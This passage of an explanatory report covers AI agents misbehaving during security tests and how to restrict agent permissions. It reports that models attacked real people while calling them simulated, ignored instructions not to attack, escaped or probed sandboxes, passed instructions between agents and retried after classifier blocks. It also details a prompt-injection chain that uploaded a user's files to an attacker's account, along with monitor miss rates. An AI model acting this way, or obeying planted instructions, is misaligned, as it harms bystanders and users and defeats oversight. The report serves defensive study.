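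AISI investigated its own case separately in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers restarted the model from just before it submitted the malicious code, but this time a simulator with no internet access generated the response to every action. In long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

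As the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the worst of them. But when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

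The UK case also undermines part of Anthropic's original defence. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, yet Mythos 5 still described the people it was targeting as simulated. Falsely telling the model it has no internet access may encourage this mistake, but the model can make it without being told that.

Despite both findings, the people who ran the tests still bear responsibility. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The open connection made a break-in possible, and the model carried it out. An evaluator can fix the connection, but a fault in the model would remain when a customer gives it a long task and a legitimate internet connection. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and notes that the filters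 in its products would add protection. The safer rule for test designers is that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026).

### The argument for realistic tests

Newer models seem to behave better, but developers and testers cannot yet tell how much of the improvement is real. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which may be better training or the newer models noticing that they were being tested.

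A simulation can make a model look better or worse behaved than it is. A model that attacks targets it recognises as imaginary may have done nothing wrong. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A model may also behave better than it would elsewhere if it suspects that researchers are testing its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did so well in their study. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the re-runs of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often, but included it in a separate test of eight models on 100 simulated scenarios.

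They still recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence. Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real people, so a model that says its targets are simulated might behave the same way outside a simulation.

Models often suspect that they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, considered this possibility in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The institute concludes that controlling advanced models must rely more on releasing them gradually and monitoring them in use. An agent can also learn a lot from inside a sandbox. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the agent's human operators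 was, and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research.

For people who want to use models for defence, tests in synthetic environments have a further limit. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's science ministry (DSIT) and its cyber security centre (NCSC), argues that these tests give only a limited understanding of how a model performs in the real world. A simulated network contains only the difficulties that its designers thought to include.

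### The argument for sealed tests

Critics of open tests are concerned first with people outside the test. The maintainer in the UK case had not agreed to take part in an experiment and could not have known there was one. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* draws a narrow engineering conclusion from the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, that the test environment is "part of the threat model, not neutral test apparatus". An evaluator should assume that the model may use anything in that environment.

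Training also exposes unfinished models to real tools. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI's most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training.

Tighter rules also have a downside when they lead to fewer tests. Anthropic paused some outside hacking evaluations after the summer's incidents. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company also did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. Keeping a model from an independent tester protects third parties from harm during that test, but it makes the public more dependent on the developer's own results.

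In July, Anthropic called on the field to weigh the realism that internet access adds to tests against the risks it introduces. After the UK case, it again called for a broader conversation about evaluating capable agents safely, in a statement reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Can isolation be enough?

Sealing a test inside a virtual machine helps only if the model cannot get out. Companies that detonate malware in virtual machines usually assume that the malware cannot escape, but that assumption is weaker for a model that can search for flaws in the virtual machine while running inside it. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a Trail of Bits researcher who tried this with GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, and was struck by how often it succeeded. The researcher concluded that an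 off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough, because even a harmless feature such as a display adds attack surface.

Green's question, whether sandboxing is sufficient to contain rogue agents, concerns the channels agents share as well as the strength of each sandbox. OpenAI's agents had separate sandboxes, but all of them could reach the same package server, where they left each other instructions that changed what other agents did. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green argues that the same pattern could produce a worm, a program that spreads by itself, if the agents belonged to different people and communicated through email or office documents.

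The UK case had a similar weakness. No agent broke out of its sandbox, but agents in separate runs influenced each other through public messages. A sandbox that protects the evaluator's computers does not necessarily isolate agents from each other. To isolate them, an evaluator has to remove every place where one agent can write and another can read, or give each agent its own copy. That may be practical for a package server, but it is not possible on the open internet.

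Isolation also has to keep working through repairs and new versions. Green notes that in September, after the Hugging Face case was public, OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model because an agent had contacted an outside chatbot. Isolation can greatly reduce the risk, but given the record of 2026, evaluators have no reason to rely on it alone.

### What a sealed test can answer

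Much of what an evaluator needs to know does not require the internet.

| Question | Can a sealed test answer it? |
|---|---|
| Can the model find and exploit a flaw in a particular program? | Yes, if the evaluator copies the program and the necessary tools into the sandbox |
| Can it take over a network of several machines without help? | Yes, for the simulated network, though a real one may have defenders who react |
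| Is it more capable than its predecessor? | Yes, unless both models complete the whole test |
| Would it attack people outside the task? | Partly, because it may recognise the simulation |
| Could it deceive real people? | Only if people who have agreed to take part play the targets |
| How often would it misbehave in ordinary use? | No |
| What is the most it could ever do? | No, and an open test cannot answer this either |

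AISI has already used a sealed test to study the fourth question. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which one language model simulated the whole environment for another, including the responses to its actions. No real person received a message. AISI learned before GPT-6 Astra's release that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The comparison is a useful warning, but the rates do not predict how often GPT-6 Astra would attack real people, because a model that recognises a simulation may act differently outside it.

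The third question gets harder as models improve. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat the most difficult range AISI had built. Those results set a high lower bound on the models' abilities, but the range can no longer measure how much more a stronger model could do. AISI can build a harder range without connecting it to the internet, for instance by adding staff who defend the network as the model attacks it.

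An open connection is hardest to justify for testing deception, even though a sealed test measures deception poorly. The evaluator would have to let the model try to fool strangers. Volunteers who know they may receive false messages will be more suspicious than an ordinary maintainer, so a test on them will probably understate the danger. An evaluator can report that bias alongside the result.

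## Setting the permissions of a checker

An evaluator who seals a test lists what the model needs and supplies nothing else. A company can do the same for the assistant that checks the supplier's email, and the list is easier to write because the assistant does the same few things with every message. The principles behind such a list are half a century old, but language models add a difficulty because an outsider may be able to get the assistant to use its permissions by writing to it.

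### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for controlling access to data. They offered the principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws.

Under *least privilege*, every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or attack and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine afterwards. Under *separation of privilege*, an action requires two keys held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so deceiving one holder is not enough to carry it out.

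Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended refusing everything that nobody has explicitly permitted, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If an administrator leaves a legitimate site off a list of permitted ones, the checker cannot reach it and somebody complains. But when a developer omits a dangerous setting from a list of forbidden ones, nobody notices until an attacker finds it, as happened with Qodo's code reviewer. Saltzer and Schroeder described all eight of their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful review but may still be acceptable.

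Least privilege is harder to apply to an AI agent than to ordinary software, because the agent chooses its own steps and nobody knows in advance what access it will need. Organisations are therefore tempted to grant too much. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical case. A company gives a purchasing agent access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker who compromises one minor tool gains all of the agent's access and can approve payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out every action.

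The purchasing agent is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging notes. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

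The user had no right to change that file. The compiler did, and it had no way to specify to the operating system whether it was using its own authority or the user's for a given task. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable tickets that identify a file and permit its use. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply one for the notes. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not have directed the notes there.

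In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. They also formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted input not influence trusted results. A language model cannot meet that requirement by itself, because everything it reads can influence everything it writes. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's compiler could have kept its tickets apart, but a model cannot do so reliably, so its designer has to decide which tickets it holds.

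Limiting a checker to what the user supplies does not fully protect it either. In February 2026, as an exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. The prompt also asked Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, Anthropic's defences inside the model had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach would have prevented the theft.

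### Two rules of two

Two software companies have each turned these principles into a quick test. *The Rule Of 2*, in *Chromium Docs*, is for programmers who work on the code behind Chrome. Willison (2025) dates it to 2019. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea to AI agents. Each rule names three risky conditions and permits at most two of them together.

| | Chromium | Meta |
|---|---|---|
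| What the rule covers | A piece of browser code | An agent during one session |
| Conditions | Handles untrustworthy input; uses an unsafe programming language; has high privilege | Processes untrustworthy input; can reach sensitive systems or private data; can change something or communicate externally |
| If all three apply | Programmers must remove one | The agent needs supervision, such as human approval |
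| Admitted gaps | Some existing code breaks the rule, and the main aim is to prevent memory errors | Agents can still make mistakes or give false answers, and users may approve actions blindly |

An unsafe language, such as C or C++, can let a badly formed file overwrite a program's memory, which can give an attacker control of the program. Chromium cites a Microsoft estimate that such errors caused about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed each year. For a checker, the rule mostly determines where to open files. Software written in an unsafe language should parse attachments inside a sandbox, where it has few privileges. The rule would not have protected CodeRabbit, whose server ran an outsider's extension without any memory error.

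Meta's rule deals with what happens after a prompt injection succeeds. In its example, an assistant reads a user's email and sends replies, and a spam message could make it forward the contents of the inbox. Meta offers three solutions. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft.

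A checker can't avoid hostile messages, because its job is to read messages that might be hostile. It must therefore give up either access to private data or the ability to act. The part that reads an employee's mail should have no way to send anything, and the part that opens links should have no access to private data.

A checker without access to private data can still harm other people, although Meta suggests that a prompt injection would then have no meaningful effect. The agents in the UK institute's July test needed only an internet connection to target strangers, and the institute now requires evaluators to justify internet access. A link checker therefore needs limits on its outgoing traffic even if it can't access private data.

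Meta also permits an agent to change conditions during a session. It could research something on the open web, then lose its connection before it opens internal systems. The connection has to stay off because any hostile text from the web remains in the conversation. Starting a new session is simpler, and a checker that handles one message at a time loses little by doing so.

Meta's rule does not prevent an agent from giving false information, which Meta lists among the lower-consequence results. For a checker, a false answer is one of the worst results, because the user may open the file based on it. Following the rule limits what an attacker can steal or change through the checker, but it does not ensure that the verdict is accurate.

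### What it may read and where it may send

The assistant rarely needs the rest of the mailbox to judge the supplier's email. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a similar case of excessive access, in which a calendar assistant can see everybody's meetings but needs only one user's. If the history matters, ordinary software can search the mailbox and report to the model only whether it contains earlier emails from this address.

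Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, offers three levels of access to a folder: read only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. A checker needs read-only access. Even then, a shortcut inside the folder can let it read a file outside the folder if the software checks the file's location before working out where the shortcut leads.

Restricting where a checker may send data is harder than it looks. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only the addresses on an allowlist. One of those addresses was Anthropic's own service, without which the product cannot work. An outside researcher found that this was enough to steal a user's files:

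1. The user's working folder contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude read the file and followed the instructions.
3. It collected other files from the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's service with the attacker's key.
4. The allowlist software saw a permitted address and let the upload through.
5. The files arrived in the attacker's account.

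The sandbox worked as designed, but Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a list of places. Permission to contact an address also gave access to every function available there, including uploads to strangers' accounts. Anthropic now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", which is close to Hardy's sense of "capability". It fixed the problem by adding a program inside the virtual machine that passes a request to the service only if the request carries the key issued for that session.

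A mail checker can run into the same problem with a malware-scanning service. If the allowlist names only the service, the checker can upload whole files, which may be confidential, as well as look up their fingerprints. The company should also specify the function, the account, the kind of data and the number of requests allowed. A small program outside the model's control can then build each request, so the model never writes one.

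Such custom programs need more scrutiny than the sandbox around them. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products held up, but that its own allowlist program failed.

### Which credentials it holds, and for how long

Keeping credentials out of a sandbox prevents an attacker from stealing them from it. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's protected store and gives the virtual machine a weaker key for the session. An administrator can cancel that key without locking the user out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which each task gets a token that records its purpose, and the agent's software exchanges the token for short-lived credentials that work for one resource and one action.

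Giving a key a short life is weak protection by itself, because a program can steal and use the key within seconds. Limiting what the key can open protects more. If the assistant's key opens only the message under examination, an attacker who steals it can read only that message, which the attacker wrote, and any earlier correspondence it quotes. The system should also check the permission each time the key is used. In another hypothetical case from the joint guidance, a customer-service agent kept relying on permissions it had checked at start-up, even after an attacker had taken over one of its components.

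A checker should not keep its memory after a check either. If an injection gets into notes that the assistant saves, the assistant reads it again in every new session. Anthropic expects this to become a bigger problem as agents keep more of their working memory. Starting afresh with each message prevents this, but the checker then loses what it learned from earlier messages. The company can keep useful lessons, such as newly discovered phishing domains, in a list maintained by people or ordinary software.

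### What it may return

If the reading model writes a paragraph explaining its verdict, the attacker may have written part of it. The explanation could persuade the user to click, or carry an injection to the next model that reads it. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* takes the strict view that an attacker who controls any of a model's input must be assumed to control all its output, so hostile text must still be treated as hostile after a model has cleaned it up.

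A fixed-form verdict leaves much less room to leak information. The assistant might have to choose among "malicious", "suspicious", "nothing found" and "could not check", and ordinary software would reject any other answer. A choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information. A hijacked model that held a 128-bit key could write it in free text as 32 hexadecimal characters, but it would need at least 64 verdicts to reveal the same key, and the attacker would have to see every one.

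The benefit disappears if the form lets the model write free text, such as comments or a supplier's name. The model should instead pick the supplier from the company's list. Attackers can still make the model choose the wrong supplier or the wrong verdict, but they cannot use the form to give instructions.

When the checker answers in a fixed form, the user doesn't get an explanation, and an analyst investigating an attack will want one. The checker can save its notes for a person to read as plain text, without working links, and keep them away from any model that can take actions.

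Files leaving a sandbox need the same caution. Chromium's programmers prefer to pass simple data, such as a grid of pixels, to the more privileged part of the browser, and Dangerzone makes its safe copies the same way. But Chromium's programmers warn that a value in a safe format may still be malicious. For example, a file name can be written to direct the program outside its intended folder. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers Pillar Security's findings about the danger of programs outside a sandbox reading what a coding agent inside has produced.

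### Separating the reader from the part that acts

Sometimes the user wants the assistant to act on the result of a check, for example by scheduling payment of the supplier's invoice if the bank details are right. In a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never sees the invoice. A quarantined model with no tools reads the invoice and stores the amount and account number under labels. The privileged model refers to these labels without seeing what they contain.

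A criminal's account number would still get through, because the privileged model passes it on unseen. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, tracks where such values come from:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to get the invoice, extract the details, compare them with the company's records and schedule the payment.
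2. A model without tools reads the invoice and fills in the values.
3. A separate piece of software runs the program and records the source of each value and who may see it.
4. Before every action, that software applies rules the company has written. One rule might refuse to pay any account number whose only source is an email.

Nothing in the invoice can add a step, because the program existed before any model read the invoice. The protection comes from ordinary software and does not depend on a model recognising an attack. CaMeL is close to what Hardy wanted for the compiler, since each value carries a record of what the system may do with it.

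CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. It also used more computation. Someone has to write and maintain its rules, and rules that are too strict lead to more questions for the user.

Performance losses are greater when an agent operates a screen, because it normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a 2026 successor by Hanna Foerster and colleagues, has the planner write the whole plan in advance, with branches for what the screen might show. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and a malicious page could still steer it down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. A checker should lose less performance, because most checks follow nearly the same plan.

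CaMeL is not designed to prevent false answers. If the invoice causes the reading model to report that everything looks normal, the program continues with that report. CaMeL therefore adds little to a fixed form for an assistant that only gives verdicts, but it is useful when the verdict leads to an action.

Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom had worked on CaMeL, described six such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). Two are the two-model pattern and CaMeL's method of writing a program first. In three others, the agent chooses from a fixed menu of actions without seeing the results, commits to a plan before reading anything untrusted, or discards text it no longer needs before the next step. In the sixth, a separate model reads each document and returns a constrained answer, and another step combines the answers. This design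 suits a mail filter well because a hostile message can corrupt only the verdict on itself.

All of these designs can fail if developers trust the reading model's output too much. Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a sub-agent's report more than a web page, even when the report's facts came from that page. The program that receives a verdict should handle it as cautiously as it would the original email. Google's action reviewer in Chrome avoids some of this risk because it never reads the page.

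### Where official guidance agrees and disagrees

The six agencies published their joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to the US cyber security agency (CISA, 2026). It covers many of the measures described above, including least privilege, credentials that expire when the job ends, and separate roles for the part that reads and the part that acts. Its broadest recommendation is that organisations use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A checker signed in to an employee's whole mailbox would not meet that recommendation, but one that sees a single message on a throwaway machine comes much closer.

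NIST, the US standards body, has less to offer so far. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* aims to adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI. The project got its present name in October 2026, after an executive order changed the government's term for AI. Its page still lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed uses, and the only detailed outline posted there is for AI that makes predictions. NIST has also published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reports wide agreement among outside commenters that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

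OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, lists prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. The six agencies think OWASP's 2025 list focuses on the models and may miss attacks specific to agents. Their reading list includes OWASP's newer list for agents, so a company that relies on OWASP should use both lists.

The joint guidance and David C, who writes for the UK agency that co-signed it, differ most clearly on filters. The guidance recommends filters that detect malicious instructions. David C is wary of blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly, and he wants designers to concentrate on limits that do not depend on a model. Adaptive attackers beat most published defences of this kind, which supports his order of priorities. Anthropic's filter still stopped most of a very strong attacker's attempts, so a filter is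 worth adding as long as no permission depends on it.

The agencies also recommend having several agents agree before an action with moderate stakes. This helps if one agent makes a random mistake, but much less if all of them read the same hostile email, since one injection may fool them all. The other agents would be better checks if they saw different evidence, such as the company's payment records.

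The joint guidance also requires human approval for high-stakes actions, and it requires designers, not the agent, to decide when to ask for it. Anthropic trusts approval less because it has seen its users accept nearly every request. After it added a sandbox to Claude Code, requests fell by 84%. These positions are compatible if the sandbox handles routine actions and people see only the few questions they can answer.

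There is less agreement on whether an agent should have its own identity. The agencies and OpenAI want each agent's identity to be separate from its user's. Anthropic has not decided between a separate identity and inheriting the user's permissions, and expects a blend of the two. A checker clearly should have its own identity, because it should have far fewer permissions than the user it protects. A separate identity also makes the checker's actions easy to find in the logs and lets staff shut it off without shutting off anything else.

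### The email assistant's permissions

The assistant described at the start can now be divided into parts. Ordinary mail software holds the mailbox credentials, a model with no tools reads the messages, and disposable machines open links and run files. Fixed rules combine the results into one of the four verdicts, which the user sees.

| Permission | Reason for granting it | Check it enables | Worst result if abused |
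|---|---|---|---|
| The reading model sees one message and its attachments, for ten minutes | It cannot judge text it has not seen | Suspicious wording, sender details or code | A false verdict; private text quoted in the message enters a session the attacker influences, but the session cannot send it |
| Mail software reports whether the sender has written before | The history helps, but the model does not need the mailbox | Whether the address fits the supplier | The reading session learns one fact about the company's contacts |
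| Lookup software sends fingerprints and domain names to one service | It is cheap and may settle the matter | Known malware and newly created domains | The service learns which files and senders the company deals with |
| A throwaway browser opens the message's links, on the public web only | Only a visit shows the page | False login pages and harmful downloads | The attacker takes over the browser and misuses its connection until the machine is wiped, or the visit triggers an action on a badly built site |
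| A sandbox with a simulated network runs the attachment for three minutes | Some malware reveals itself only when it runs | Hidden behaviour | Malware breaks out onto the host machine, which should hold no company data |
| Accounts software compares the invoice's bank details with its records and answers "match" or "no match" | A harmless file can contain a fraud | Changed bank details | An attacker who could see the answers could confirm a guessed account number |
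| Mail software quarantines or releases that message | The verdict has to have an effect | None; this carries out the verdict | A harmful message reaches the user, or a genuine one waits |

Each row looks tolerable alone, but permissions can be dangerous in combination. If the reading model could write or choose the addresses that the browser opens, an injection could use them to leak private text quoted in the message. Ordinary software should therefore select links by a fixed rule, such as taking the first five, and copy them exactly from the message. The browser should open links that contain long random codes only if the user approves, for the reasons given earlier.

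The design also withholds some permissions that a general email assistant would have:

- The assistant cannot send email, so the user has to write to the supplier. An injection cannot use the company's address to deceive anyone else.
- The browser has no cookies or saved passwords. It cannot check a page behind a login, and has to answer "could not check".
- No part can upload a file to an outside scanner. The company loses other people's analysis of new malware, but a confidential document stays private.
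- No part can delete a message, change its own permissions or make a payment.

For the supplier's invoice, the mail software hands over the message, and the lookup software finds no record of the file. The reading model classifies the wording as ordinary. Because the link contains a long code, the browser waits for the user to decide whether to open it. The sandbox records no harmful behaviour, but the accounts software returns "no match" for the bank details. Under the rules, that makes the invoice "suspicious" regardless of the reading model's result, and the user phones the supplier on the number already on record.

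OpenAI suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious result it can produce before another person or system must make an independent decision. If an attacker fools every part of this assistant that reads the message, the result is a false "nothing found" report and a harmful email in the inbox. A payment to the wrong account would still need the accounts software to report a match, and the attacker's text cannot change the company's records.

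If the user later asks the assistant to send replies too, that calculation has to be redone. The new permission would let an attacker's text reach other people under the company's name, so that permission should go to a separate assistant that never reads the suspicious message.

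## Testing that the limits hold and responding when they fail

The email assistant's permissions table lists what each part is supposed to reach, but the machines may be set up differently. When Claude models broke into real companies during tests, both Anthropic and its partner Irregular believed the machines had no internet access. Anthropic later acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped expose the mistake sooner.

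### Checks before a run

Staff can look for such mistakes by starting the sandbox exactly as it will run and trying, from inside, to reach places it should block. For the sandbox that runs the supplier's attachment, these include a public website (by name and by numerical address), the company's internal network, the cloud provider's service for issuing credentials, and any neighbouring sandbox. Staff should also try a connection that the sandbox permits. If that connection fails too, the test may be broken, and the other failures don't show that the sandbox is blocking anything. Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation, which makes sense because settings may have changed since the last one.

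A connection test can find routes that someone left open, but it won't find flaws in the permitted ones. OpenAI's agents got out through the one server they were allowed to use, which would have passed a connection test.

Anthropic asks outside evaluators to first have the model under test attack its own sandbox to find flaws. The model reads the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the trial runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. UK AISI's *SandboxBench* offers 15 ready-made challenges of this kind, including some that test whether a model can find planted credentials.

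A short trial is weak evidence that the limits hold, because the evaluation itself may involve thousands of runs. If a model finds a way out in one run in 1,000, ten trial runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing it, but 1,000 real runs would have about a 63% chance of at least one escape. Anthropic therefore advises testing at length.

Victims may not notice a break-in, as Anthropic's July incidents showed. A marked dummy credential, often called a canary, can reveal a theft. It looks like a real password or key but opens nothing, and because no legitimate program has a reason to use it, any attempt to do so raises an alarm. If the Python package scanner had held only dummy credentials, the model's attempt to use them would have alerted the company without letting the model in. The alarm has to be outside the sandbox so that code inside cannot switch it off. The absence of an alarm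 doesn't prove that nothing was stolen, because a thief may copy a credential and never try it.

The same method works for text. After the exercise in which a prompt tricked Claude Code into sending away a colleague's cloud credentials, Anthropic's staff discussed the prompt in an internal chat. When someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat, the company added a marked string to the discussion so that staff would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

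The model's instructions must also be true and state which systems are in scope, unlike the prompts in Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic now recommends phrasing a limit as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a description ("You do not have internet access"). If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but the description becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

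O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases. Stating the sandbox's rules cut this by 68% to 96%, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*. Clear rules are worth writing but cannot replace the sandbox, since in the UK institute's re-runs Mythos 5 sometimes ignored an explicit instruction not to attack.

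Before the model starts, someone should also complete the task by the intended route in the same environment. In both the UK and the Anthropic incidents, some agents turned to real systems when that route was closed or they wrongly believed it was. A model also needs an acceptable way to give up, which the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 lacked.

The email assistant can stop and answer "could not check". Before deploying it, staff can send it a harmless file, a malware sample whose behaviour they know, and a link to an offline page, and confirm that each gets the right verdict.

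### How much human approval catches

Figures for Claude Code suggest that asking a person to approve each action catches little, though it is tempting to rely on approval where isolation is inconvenient because it takes little engineering. Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of requests. In August 2026, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rejection rate for individual requests at 3%.

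A high approval rate matters only if some of the requests are dangerous. Anthropic also tested how people respond to such requests, and the website Hyrax reports that testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code cut approval requests by 84%, so a session that would have produced 100 produces 16, well short of 50. The sandbox's main benefit is limiting what the commands inside it can reach, rather than improving the user's attention, since even testers early in a session missed about five in six dangerous commands. A careless approval can still let a command run outside the sandbox. The drawback, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability.

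People push back more on plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Some of them probably just want the work done differently, so the figure does not measure how well they spot danger. Still, a plan explains what the steps are for, which is hard to tell from a single command. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt Claude more often while it works.

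The email assistant should therefore ask its user very few questions, and only ones the user can answer. It can ask whether to open a private invoice link, because the user may know what the link is for, but it should not ask whether a sandbox may start a particular Windows program.

### What automatic checks still miss

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model called a classifier approves or blocks each proposed action before it happens. In the test Hyrax describes, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during a session. Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

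According to the blog gu-log (2026), the false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real actions, but the miss rate comes from only 52 real examples. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier works in two stages. Adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of simulated data thefts it missed from 1.8% to 5.7%. A company with very sensitive data might reasonably prefer the first stage alone and accept more interruptions from false alarms.

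Some harmful actions are hard for any such classifier to catch:

- The action may look like the assigned job. Auto mode would have blocked very few of the research model's actions in Anthropic's July incidents, possibly because they resembled an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow.
- The request may come from the user, as in Anthropic's exercise with the cloud credentials.
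- The data may leave through a permitted address, as when Claude Cowork uploaded files to an attacker's account with Anthropic.

An agent can also try again after a block, and Mythos 5 often did when Anthropic replayed parts of its run with auto mode on. After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true chance is probably lower. Anthropic saw Mythos 5 make only simple changes and expects auto mode would generally have stopped it.

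Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic warns auto mode cannot replace careful human review when important infrastructure is at stake. Most users were clicking through dozens of requests without reviewing them carefully, so the classifier is an improvement. But a payment or a change to a production system still needs a person who has time to examine it.

### Live monitoring and later review

AISI contained its July incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. General security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, which an agent had used to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, it might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring of each evaluation that can flag or block actions outside the evaluation's scope.

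Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the summer's incidents was that "they weren't being monitored". This is a little harsh on AISI, whose general monitoring did catch the problem, but it fits Anthropic's tests well. Anthropic found those runs months later, although each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to stop it.

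Later review cannot prevent harm, but it can show how widespread a problem is if it covers the right records. Anthropic's first review relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The missed runs included the fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases is some evidence that the method works, though it could still miss an incident that left none of the signs the scan looked for.

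Anthropic also tested which of its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents.

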